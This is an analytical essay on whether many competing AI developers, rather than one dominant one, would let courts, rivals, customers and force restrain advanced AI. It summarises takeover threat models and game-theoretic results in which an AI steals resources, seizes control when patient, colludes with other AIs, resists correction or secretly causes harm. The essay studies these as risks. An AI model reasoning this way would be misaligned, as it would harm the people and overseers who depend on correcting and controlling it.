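# Can Society Restrain Advanced AI? Many Developers Compared with One Dominant Developer

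## The question and its terms

Most AI safety research tries to build systems whose goals people would endorse. A separate question is what would restrain a powerful system if that effort failed, or if the people in charge of the system had bad aims. The candidates are the checks that restrain people and companies today: courts, competitors, customers who can leave and, as a last resort, force. Writers disagree about whether these would work on AI much more capable than people, and about whether it would help to have many developers building such AI side by side rather than one far ahead of the rest.

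Suppose an AI system runs a large group of data centres that need cooling water, so acquiring a stretch of riverside farmland would serve its goal. Two hundred families own the land and refuse to sell. The system is capable of forging the title deeds, bribing the registrar or sending machines to take the land.

If ten companies run ten comparable systems, the families can hire one of the other nine to find the forgery, and the court can hire another to check its work. The rival companies hold property under the same registry, so they have their own reasons to oppose a forger, and the forger's customers can switch to any of them. If no comparable system exists, the court still sits and the law still forbids the theft, but nobody can tell a good forgery from a true deed, the customers have no equivalent to switch to, and the police face an opponent that plans better than they do. The families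 then depend on the system's values and on whatever it still needs from people.

The number of AI systems does not by itself determine whether society can restrain them. Ten systems might agree to divide the farmland among themselves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers collusion against people as well as competition between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. It also considers two well-behaved systems that fight over resources although neither set out to harm anyone. A lone dominant system, meanwhile, might still do better by obeying the law than by breaking it. The economist Robin Hanson, for one, trusts shared law more than shared values.

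### From ten developers to one

Multipolar development means that several independent actors build AI of similar capability and none can impose its will on the rest. In winner-take-all development, one actor, human or AI, gains a lead that the others can no longer contest. Many cases fall between these extremes: three firms may be within months of each other while a dozen trail by a year, or a leader may stay ahead only as long as it never pauses. We can measure how many firms are near the front today, but we can only forecast where the race will end, and forecasts disagree. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), at most one party could win a race to AGI or to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the term "singleton fallacy" for the belief that one company would build AGI and control it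 through scale and an early start. It describes what has replaced that model as more distributed and more stable.

The two disagree less than they seem to. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* uses "AGI" to mean a system that can reliably plan and carry out complex tasks across domains. Several firms can sell a system like that as a commercial product. But a competitive market in such products is weak evidence about who would end up with a different kind of system, one that could overpower every rival.

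The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for the far end of the range. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Even a single moral code could count, if everyone followed it and it enforced itself. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

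Ten AI systems bound by a treaty that none of them could break might together form a singleton, so the term doesn't mean the same thing as "one AI company wins". People under such a singleton would have as little outside help as people under a single AI system.

A decisive strategic advantage is the position from which an actor could create a singleton. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the actor must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Whether a technology provides the advantage also depends on when it is used and against whom. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000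 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI system without the advantage could therefore still do enormous harm, although rivals would have room to resist.

An example from Bostrom's book shows how a modest lead could become decisive. A project needs one year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and progress is much faster in the last three months. The nearest rival starts six months after the leader, so the leader finishes at month twelve and the rival reaches crossover at month fifteen. The leader can use the three months in between to disable the rival, even though the race would have looked close to an observer during the six months when both projects were improving.

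The example depends entirely on the sudden steepening, which critics doubt. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper written to refute Bostrom's argument, objects that the argument needs intelligence to grow at a rapidly accelerating rate, yet Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives more practical reasons for doubt. Progress may be continuous enough that no single step confers the advantage. Robotics advances slowly, which limits how fast a leader could manufacture weapons. A rival with good spies could also steal the leader's trained model and catch up at once, if it had the skill to use and improve it.

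People also disagree about how large an advantage a developer would need to dominate. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post, one participant disputed the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this too strict, because a project could instead overpower the armies that matter or steal faster than the world economy grows. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise.

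Bostrom's 2005 note shows why the number of powers at the top matters. When one state adopts a ruinous system, he observes, other processes limit the damage: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, some of its people emigrate, technology filters in from abroad, or the example of a better-run country encourages reform. None of these would operate in a bad singleton. This is an early argument for having many powers, but it is based on states, whose rulers need taxpayers and soldiers and lose something when they leave. The remedies are also slow, and emigration and reform have often come after a great many people had already suffered.

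Bostrom made an equally serious case for the other side. Independent powers can get stuck in arms races and other contests that hurt all of them, and a singleton could stop these. He thought life originating on Earth would more likely than not end up under a singleton.

### What "many" can mean

People who say that AI should be in many hands can have quite different things in mind, and the differences decide which restraints would work. There are at least four things to count:

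- developers, meaning independent organisations able to train a system close to the best;
- AI systems in operation;
- people in control, meaning those whose consent the systems' operators need before the systems act;
- owners of the chips on which the systems run, who could switch them off.

If one developer runs a million copies of one model on its own chips, there are many AI systems but only one developer, one model and one owner of the chips. The copies share the same trained parameters, so they have the same flaws, and a copy that inspects another copy's work has the same blind spots. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the related point that relying on one AI system, even a well-intentioned one, leaves no redundancy and no distributed check if its goals are subtly wrong.

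Other combinations are just as possible. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a single developer can give control to thousands of people, including some who would misuse it. Ten developers may rent their chips from the same two owners, which gives those two a veto over all ten. Or ten developers may work in one country whose government takes command of them in an emergency. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that a state with a monopoly on the strongest AI might use it for surveillance and build an unshakable totalitarian regime. The number of firms that had developed the AI would make little difference to that state's citizens.

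### Sanction, exit and counter-force

A social constraint is a limit on a party's behaviour that comes from what others will do in response, rather than from that party's own values. It works through three channels, each of which can act on AI systems and on the developers who build and run them.

Sanction is the most familiar channel. Most drivers stay near the speed limit because they could lose their licences for speeding. Authorities can fine a developer or withdraw its permission to operate, and they can deprive an AI system of computing power or shut it down. A sanction restrains only if it is credible, meaning that those who must impose it would rather do so than not. A town will probably not close its only hospital for breaking safety rules, so the threat of closure does little to restrain managers who know this.

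Exit means taking one's work, business or property to a rival, as when a customer changes banks after a hidden fee. It is possible only if there is a rival to go to. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage over that vendor, and would be left without capable AI if it excluded it. Staff can also leave a developer, and users can stop using a particular AI system, although this gives them no leverage over a system that no longer needs users.

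Counter-force stops the act itself or undoes it. A shop guard can take back a stolen coat without persuading the thief, so this channel can work even on a party that is indifferent to punishment. Christiano had counter-force in mind in the 2014 discussion when he judged that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The force used against AI systems would probably have to come from other AI systems. A participant in the same discussion transcribed a 2007 talk in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that people would think too slowly to monitor advanced AI, and proposed that AI systems monitor each other under a constitution that gave each of them an interest in stopping violators.

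The distinction between the two parties matters because a restraint on one may not affect the other. A fine gives a developer a reason to control its AI, but achieves nothing if the developer has already lost that control. An obedient AI system offers no protection from a developer who tells it to do harm. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* forecasts that users will abandon uncooperative systems, regulators will reject them and more cooperative alternatives will outcompete them. This combines exit and sanction. It assumes that people can recognise an uncooperative system in time, and that the system or its developer still depends on their approval. The paper concedes that decentralization alone "guarantees nothing".

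People's leverage over an AI is what they can withhold from it, or the losses they can impose on it if cooperation fails. All three channels depend on this leverage, which would shrink as an AI did more without human help.

### How the dispute arose

The best-known statement of the case for spreading AI widely is OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015, which said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The new non-profit laboratory had a billion dollars in commitments from its backers and promised to share any patents with the world. According to a second-hand account, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, reasoned that a large number of competing systems would check each other, and that independent AI systems would stop bad ones much as people work together to stop criminals. Musk told the journalist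 Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The founding announcement also said that when human-level AI comes within reach, the world will need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. That aim is hard to reconcile with distributing AI widely. By February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, Musk was complaining that OpenAI, created as a counterweight to Google, had become a closed-source company effectively controlled by Microsoft. Altman disputed this description of the Microsoft partnership.

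The launch set off an argument about openness, which Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described as dividing the AI safety community as well as the public. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom wrote that more openness seemed mostly beneficial in the short term but that its long-term effects were much harder to judge. Openness makes a singleton less likely, which he saw as partly a drawback because a singleton could solve problems that rival powers cannot. He also doubted that a multipolar world would stay multipolar. *Superintelligence* allows for a singleton that forms later, after several powers have come through the first transition to machine intelligence together. One reason is that human organisations can grow only so large, because employees have interests of their own and may quit, shirk or sell secrets. An organisation made of copies of one AI could avoid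 much of this and keep growing where a human firm would stall. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives a reason against a single system, which is that its makers would have to get its goals right in one attempt, with no second system to fall back on.

### What could settle it

This dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether AI development will remain distributed among many developers, and the second is whether that would restrain anyone if it does.

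On the first, measurements of computing power and of the gaps between developers show the current situation. Models of races between developers show under what conditions a lead grows or shrinks, and the history of earlier technologies shows how long leaders kept their secrets. None of these can rule out a sudden, unprecedented jump.

The second is harder to study. A formal model can prove that rivals restrain an AI given certain assumptions about what each side wants and can do, but the result depends on those assumptions, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models* concedes that a strategy of playing several AGIs against each other is difficult to formalize. Legal and economic analysis can establish whether existing rules cover an AI agent and who would pay for the harm it does. War games put people in the roles of ministers and executives and record what they choose. Written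 scenarios trace a chain of events in detail but may omit people who would affect the outcome; *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual AI takeover for assuming a passive public, and argues that backlash and institutional constraint are at least as plausible. History provides real cases of dominance and resistance, though always among people who needed one another. Experiments with groups of AI agents test actual AI systems, but at low stakes and current levels of ability. The incidents of 2026 come closest to a live test because regulators, customers and rivals had to respond to real misconduct, although the developers involved still needed all of them.

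## Models in which rivals, sanctions and trade restrain an AI

Economists have long studied how weak people fare under strong ones, such as farmers within reach of raiders or under a lord whom no court can punish. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this work to AI and is more optimistic than much of the AI safety literature, even though it accepts many of the pessimists' assumptions. Its AI gives no weight to human welfare, seeks resources, and for most of the paper is far too strong for anyone to punish. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson considers four versions of this situation, each with less protection for people than the one before.

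### Sanctions that people would carry out

In the first version, a government can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or spend resources on a sanction, taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished.

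The AI's choice therefore depends on whether the sanction is credible. Suppose people would lose 50 from a theft and 20 from imposing a sanction. They would punish the theft, and the AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. But suppose hospitals and power grids run on the AI, so people would lose 80 by restricting it. They would rather lose the 50, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts that some theft would go unpunished, as some crime does today because perfect enforcement would cost too much. By the same logic, the more people depend on the AI, the larger the thefts it can commit without being punished.

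The AI in this game can only buy or steal. It can't hide the theft, weaken the police beforehand or make others more dependent on it, although a capable system would have reason to try all of these.

### Rivals to flee to

In the second version, the AI can evade or undo any sanction, but other AIs of equal strength control the neighbouring areas, and people can move part of their zinc production from one area to another. The game now repeats forever. In each period, the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" by taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave permanently.

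Let S be the AI's gain in a period when it steals everything, T its gain from skimming, and s what it collects in each period after people have left. Thompson assumes that S > T > s and that buying zinc yields less than s. The AI's patience also matters. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, ten units next period are worth nine units now.

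An AI that skims forever gets T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). An AI that steals everything gets S at once and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so the AI holds back only if δ is at least about 0.78. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 30/0.1 = 300, while stealing is worth 100 + 9/0.1 = 190. At δ = 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything in the first period.

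Even the patient AI never buys the zinc, because it always gains more by skimming. Having rivals nearby makes it steal less, but people still get nothing in return.

Flight gives people even this much protection only under fairly demanding conditions. The rival has to take less from newcomers than the local AI would take from people who stayed after a theft. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but neither may be true. People also have to survive the first theft, since they leave only afterward. Finally, their property has to be movable. The families with the riverside farmland could not take the land with them, and it was what the AI wanted.

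### One AI and no exit

In the third version, people cannot turn to a competing AI, because one AI is far stronger than its rivals or because the AIs collude. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, Thompson thinks people would probably still avoid catastrophe. A ruler who expects to collect from the same people for many years has an "encompassing interest" in what they produce. If he takes everything this year, they will have little reason to produce much next year. A monopolist AI can instead tax people and leave them enough to keep working. It prefers this to stealing everything when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

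This is the same inequality as in the case with rivals, and the same numbers again give a threshold of 0.78. Without rivals, the AI's later income falls to s because people produce less rather than because they leave, but the loss is the same. So in this model, the presence of rivals does not by itself make an AI more willing to hold back.

What rivalry does change is where people stand after a theft. Those who can flee lose only what the new AI takes from them, while those under a monopolist lose everything in every later period. Rivalry may also change the sizes of T and s, and here the effects pull in opposite directions. The lowest δ at which the AI holds back is (S − T)/(S − s), which gives the following thresholds:

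| Situation | S | T | s | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| After a theft, everyone leaves | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Rivals also compete by taking less | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |

If people can leave easily, the AI has more to lose by robbing them. But if AIs compete for residents by skimming less, people are better off while the arrangement lasts, and each AI has less income to protect and more reason to grab everything. Thompson treats T and s as fixed numbers, so we can't use his model to determine which effect would be larger.

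He also sets a low standard for what counts as avoiding catastrophe. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. That may well be right, but most people would still call the outcome a catastrophe.

The argument then depends on the AI being patient, which Thompson expects because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that making AIs short-sighted, as some researchers have proposed for safety, could backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models* seems to reach the opposite result. In its model, an AI earns a reward each period, faces some chance that people will shut it down, and can seize permanent control by giving up a one-time amount of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods'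 reward and seizing control is worth 99, minus the reward given up. The AI therefore takes over unless it would have to give up more than about 49 periods' reward. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth about two periods' reward and taking over at most one, so the AI leaves people in charge even if it could take over without giving up any reward.

The results are compatible because they describe different stages. Thompson's monopolist can no longer be punished, while the AI in the takeover model can still be shut down. Together, they suggest that a patient AI would seize control first and tax moderately afterwards. An AI's short-sightedness would help people while they can still shut it down and hurt them once they can't. However, the takeover model assumes a single AI whose attempts always succeed, so it cannot show whether rivals able to foil an attempt would deter even a patient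 AI.

Trade can restrain a monopolist only if the monopolist also wants what people produce. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even an AI that is better than people at making zinc may leave the zinc to them, because its computing power may have more valuable uses. This holds only while supporting human workers costs less than replacing them, and Mohseni has proposed a counter-model in which AI needs people less over time.

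### Payment in advance

In the last version, the AI meets people only once, so it has no reason to leave them anything for next time. Thompson's example is a world with many powerful AIs, each with only a tenuous claim to the zinc, so that none could count on collecting later what it left behind. This complicates the case for having many AIs. Competition in the second version helped people only when each AI had a secure territory, and if several AIs can raid the same people, each has a reason to do so before the others.

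In this version, people move first. The AI would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can then steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. If the zinc is worth 20 to the AI on delivery and the next-best use of the AI's effort is worth 12, it pays in advance when its discount factor over the waiting time, Thompson's β, is at least 12/20, or 0.6. In general, it pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where I is the value of ignoring people and E is the value of trading with them. People deliver as promised because otherwise the AI would take what they have. A less patient AI leaves them alone at subsistence, since stealing so little isn't worth its effort.

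Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. He describes it as the bleakest of his cases for people, which is a little odd given his payoffs. People who are paid in advance get the full value of a sale, whereas people under a monopolist lose part of their output every period and get nothing in return. Perhaps he expects much less trade.

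The threat to stop producing works because nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet. It does not protect things that already exist, such as land, water and ore in the ground. The families by the river cannot withhold their farmland from an AI that can occupy it. An AI that needs nothing from people is harder still to restrain, because it might harm them as a side effect of its work. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to be more careful if the terms were cheap enough to define and enforce, but it might not want anything they could offer.

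He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is impatient. This follows from his payoffs, but only for an AI that wants goods people have to keep making. It doesn't cover an AI that wants people's land, or one that wants people gone because they might build a rival.

### Law among the powerful

In Thompson's games, only the victims respond to a theft. Other AIs might respond as well if they need rules to live by among themselves. The best-known argument of this kind is *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), written after a workshop where most participants had agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law mattered more. He compared people living among vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a foreign country to retire in, with some property but few skills to sell.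 The retiree would look for low prices and safety from theft, and wouldn't much care how the locals answer surveys about their values. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as among themselves, Hanson expected people's property to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in the new world.

Hanson's readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate people. In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he pointed out that the rest of society could do the same to retirees today and doesn't. Such an attack is difficult to organise, and everyone who joins has to wonder whether their own group will be next. A well-integrated group also hears about the plan early and has friends and business partners who would suffer from it. The protection Hanson describes therefore depends on robots gaining power gradually while they live and trade among people.

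Most people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to protect retirees that AIs may not have to protect humans. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace tried to separate the protections that depend on human feelings from those that don't. She had been sceptical of Hanson's claim because an AI that could use a person's resources much better than the person does would seem to gain by taking them. But she noticed that this reasoning considers only one AI dealing with one person. In a large group where nobody is stronger than all the rest combined, law works as a commitment by the majority to side with whoever is under attack. To rob a weak minority, a plotter would have to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone he approached might report him. Those who joined would also have to worry about being the next target. Neither obstacle depends on empathy.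 Grace thought that empathy and conformity probably also help to keep law stable, but that they contribute less.

On her account, the protection would fail if one AI were more powerful than everyone else combined, because it would need no allies to form a majority. Three AIs that together matched the rest of the world would find it much easier to plot than millions of people would, so a multipolar world with only a handful of leading systems might still offer people little safety. A clear dividing line between people and AIs would also be dangerous, because each AI could expect the others to take the AI side, and robbing people would set less of a precedent for robbing other AIs. Grace therefore thought people would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, all under the same law.

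The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. He finds that limits on officials last only if the officials do better by respecting them. Law restrains the powerful when others can coordinate to punish violations. AIs could face the same coordination problem. Suppose one of ten equally strong AIs robs people, and it takes six of the other nine to stop it. An AI that acts alone would be harmed in the fight and achieve nothing, so each will hold back unless it expects five more to join. The theft might therefore continue even if all nine want it to stop.

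Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that coordinating punishment without a central enforcer requires a shared standard of which acts are punishable. But AIs could share a clear standard that protects their property from one another while letting them divide up ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection with the example of a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would conclude that he steals from other people. Two AIs might not even need to judge each other by past conduct if they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. The supplement compares human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. We can't predict how the human residents would change those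 laws, but we can be fairly confident that the mice would not keep the property.

The blogger Guive recently defended Hanson's position in *The case for AI property rights*. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to do so. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and confiscate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. His argument would hold even if human labour became worthless, which distinguishes it from Salib and Goldstein's (2026) case for giving AIs basic rights to own property and make contracts.

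Guive admits that AIs could settle on a different focal point. An AI that could defeat everyone alone would not need property law, but he puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion, which might produce such an AI, at only 5 to 10%. AIs with superhuman skill at making agreements could agree to protect only one another. He doubts that they could do this perfectly, since neural networks are hard to read even for the systems that run on them, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. AIs could also exclude people simply for being human. Guive answers, much as Grace does, that if many kinds of AI gradually enter human organisations, the division between people and AIs will be less obvious.

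That last answer seems the least secure. People have kept property law among themselves for centuries while owning animals, and few worry that this puts their own property at risk. Animals, however, can't sign contracts or lend money as people can. The argument from law looks most plausible for a gradual transition, when AIs would hold shares in the same companies as people and rely on the same courts. It is weaker for a later period in which AIs could replace those institutions with their own.

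### The chance of an ally

None of these arguments requires any AI to care about people, but if there are many AIs, some might. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are safer in the second situation and might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

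If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%. But if all ten are bound to be aligned or misaligned together, that chance stays at 10%. This would be the case for ten copies of one model, and might be for ten models from different companies that used the same faulty training method. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, and researchers can at least measure how similar current models are.

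One aligned AI may also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass", and the answer changes a great deal with how many that is:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | If chances are independent | If all share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 10% |
| At least 6 | under 0.02% | 10% |

Independence makes it more likely that people have at least one ally, but it makes a friendly majority almost impossible. Which effect matters more depends on what the allies would have to do. One aligned AI might be enough to find a forged title deed and show it to a court. It probably couldn't stop nine others from occupying the farmland, and it might fail to stop even one that was preparing a biological weapon, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

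Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, even if some of those AIs mean them well. If such wars were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI could be safer. They tentatively judge that many AIs would be safer, but do not estimate how likely lasting conflict would be.

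## Models in which restraint weakens as AI needs people less

Thompson's AI keeps dealing with people because they produce something it wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as that need fades. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners, and several well-known hopes about AI depend on it. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage, which Thompson also relies on, to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects people to keep their bargaining power as long as they remain indispensable. Mohseni accepts that AI's dependence on people protects them and tries to calculate how much dependence that protection requires.

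### What the AI will pay for help

The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. People get a share x and the AI keeps the rest. The outcome depends mainly on how much people need and how well the AI can do without them.

Before AI, people had all the resources. AI makes those resources more productive in human hands, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share, which Mohseni calls x_h. He sets their payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is the productivity of the resources, which equals 1 before AI. Their payoff before AI was therefore 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, and they reach that payoff again when sx = 1. If AI makes resources five times as productive, x_h is 1/5.

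The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its normal productivity that it keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them a share only if cooperation leaves it with more than it could produce alone.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and full human cooperation. At θ = 0.7, it would produce 70 alone. If it gives people a quarter of the resources and they cooperate, it produces 75, and people get more than the share they need to return to where they were (x_h = 0.2), so both sides gain. At θ = 0.85, the AI would produce 85 alone, so it will give up at most 0.15 of the resources, which is less than people need. In general, the AI will give up at most 1 − θ, so exchange can work only if θ < 1 − x_h, which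 is 0.8 here. If people need a still larger share to keep the workforce and infrastructure running, that share sets the limit instead.

The AI's raw capability does not affect this limit. An AI ten times as capable would produce 700 alone and 750 with help, and make the same choice.

Below the limit, a good deal is possible, but people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down. Suppose a breakdown would cost people half their old payoff, for example because the AI would then compete with them for land and energy. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power could offer them about 8% of the resources, just enough to match what they would have after a breakdown. They would accept, even though the deal would leave them half as well off as before AI. This could happen even if the AI depended on them completely. When Mohseni tried about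 16,000 combinations of values, a deal that benefited both sides existed in 62% of them but was reached in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

People's second source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI if the talks failed. Mohseni measures this damage, γ, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full cooperation. If the AI no longer needs people, γ must exceed x_h for the threat to work. Suppose x_h is 0.2. If people could destroy 10 of the 40 units the AI could produce, γ is 0.25, which is large enough to secure their 0.2. If the AI's output grows to 400 units and people can still destroy only 10, γ falls to 0.025, which is too small.

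Some partnerships in nature last even though the partners are very unequal, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni responds to this apparent counterexample by arguing that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job they had done. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

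### Competition for human partners

If several AIs want human help, they will bid against each other. Mohseni models this by assuming that people can work with only one AI and the others must produce without them. Each AI raises its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when people get a share of 1 − θ.

Competition can therefore help people a lot while AIs still depend on them. At θ = 0.5, people could get half the resources, even if a single AI with strong bargaining power would have offered them much less. At θ = 0.9, the bidding stops at 0.1, half of what people need in the example. A hundred bidders would stop at the same point as two, because none will offer more than human help is worth. AIs run by one developer may not bid against each other.

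People also compete with one another. Suppose five towns can each supply the technicians who maintain a data centre's cooling pumps, and the AI needs only one town's technicians. Any town that asks for a high price will lose the work to one that asks for less. The price falls until the town that wins the work is no better off than it would be without the deal, however badly the AI needs the pumps. If the five towns formed a union, or if only one town had the skills, the AI would have to pay much more.

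Leverage over AI thus belongs to whoever controls an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere. At present that might be advanced chips or the machines that make them. In a numerical example, Mohseni gives 5% of the population control of such an input, and assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. The small group stays above its old standard of living until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares about no one. The rest need the AI to care about them a good deal by the time θ is 0.5 to stay above theirs. The gap comes from the two assumptions about bargaining power and losses, because when Mohseni sets both to the small group's levels, the rest need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

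The same reasoning complicates the idea of controlling AI by controlling computing power. A government or company that can cut off the chips has leverage, but it may use it for its own benefit.

### When the AI needs nobody

Once θ reaches 1 and people can no longer do serious damage, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight α, which runs from 0, if the AI pursues only its own goal, to 1, if it pursues only people's welfare. If κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, α must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63). With x_h at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10, 0.97 when κ is 100 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units of measurement, but the trend is that a more capable AI must give people's welfare more weight, because it gives up more progress toward its own goal with each unit of resources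 it leaves them.

This trend depends on the assumption that the AI always wants more resources. An AI that wanted a fixed number of paperclips would have little use for more resources after making them. When Mohseni repeated his calculations with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination of values required an α of 0.9 or more. But the AI still had to care somewhat about people in 63% of cases, because even an AI with modest goals has no reason to leave people a share unless it cares about them or needs them.

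Supporting people might also come to require very few resources. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, x_h shrinks at the rate that κ grows, and the required α stops rising. In the example, α would stay at 0.97 if κ went from 100 to 1,000 while s went from 5 to 50. Mohseni answers that people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni credits Matthew Barnett with the argument that such an AI would also have less reason to harm them. He agrees that people would lose nothing, even though trade would end, if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But people are in danger if the AI wants the same resources they do. It could get them without a war by outbidding people for farmland and electricity. Mohseni adds that people may value the ability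 to correct an AI as well as what they consume, and even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist correction. In his model, better oversight strengthens that reason, because an AI has more to lose from correction that works.

Barnett's own essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), is mainly about AIs that are not yet strong enough to take over. Like Salib and Goldstein, he would give them legal rights. He argues that an AI without rights has to hide its goals or try to escape, while one that can own property can pursue its goals openly. In the comments on the essay, he gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and is about as capable as a person. Theft could get it shut down, so it does better by trading. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that an AI allowed to own property might get even more paperclips if it also secretly released a pandemic, since AIs don't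 get sick. A legal right to trade doesn't remove an AI's incentive to cheat when it would gain by cheating. Barnett's example and his wider argument both depend on someone still being able to shut the AI down. He never claimed that his argument covered every possible AI.

It is unclear whether institutions would keep protecting people who had lost their leverage. Mohseni says that if AI remains an obedient tool, this depends on how much its owners care about everyone else. If AIs act for themselves, a law restrains them only while the penalty for breaking it is large enough to deter them, and somebody has to impose that penalty. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on whether that AI cares about them.

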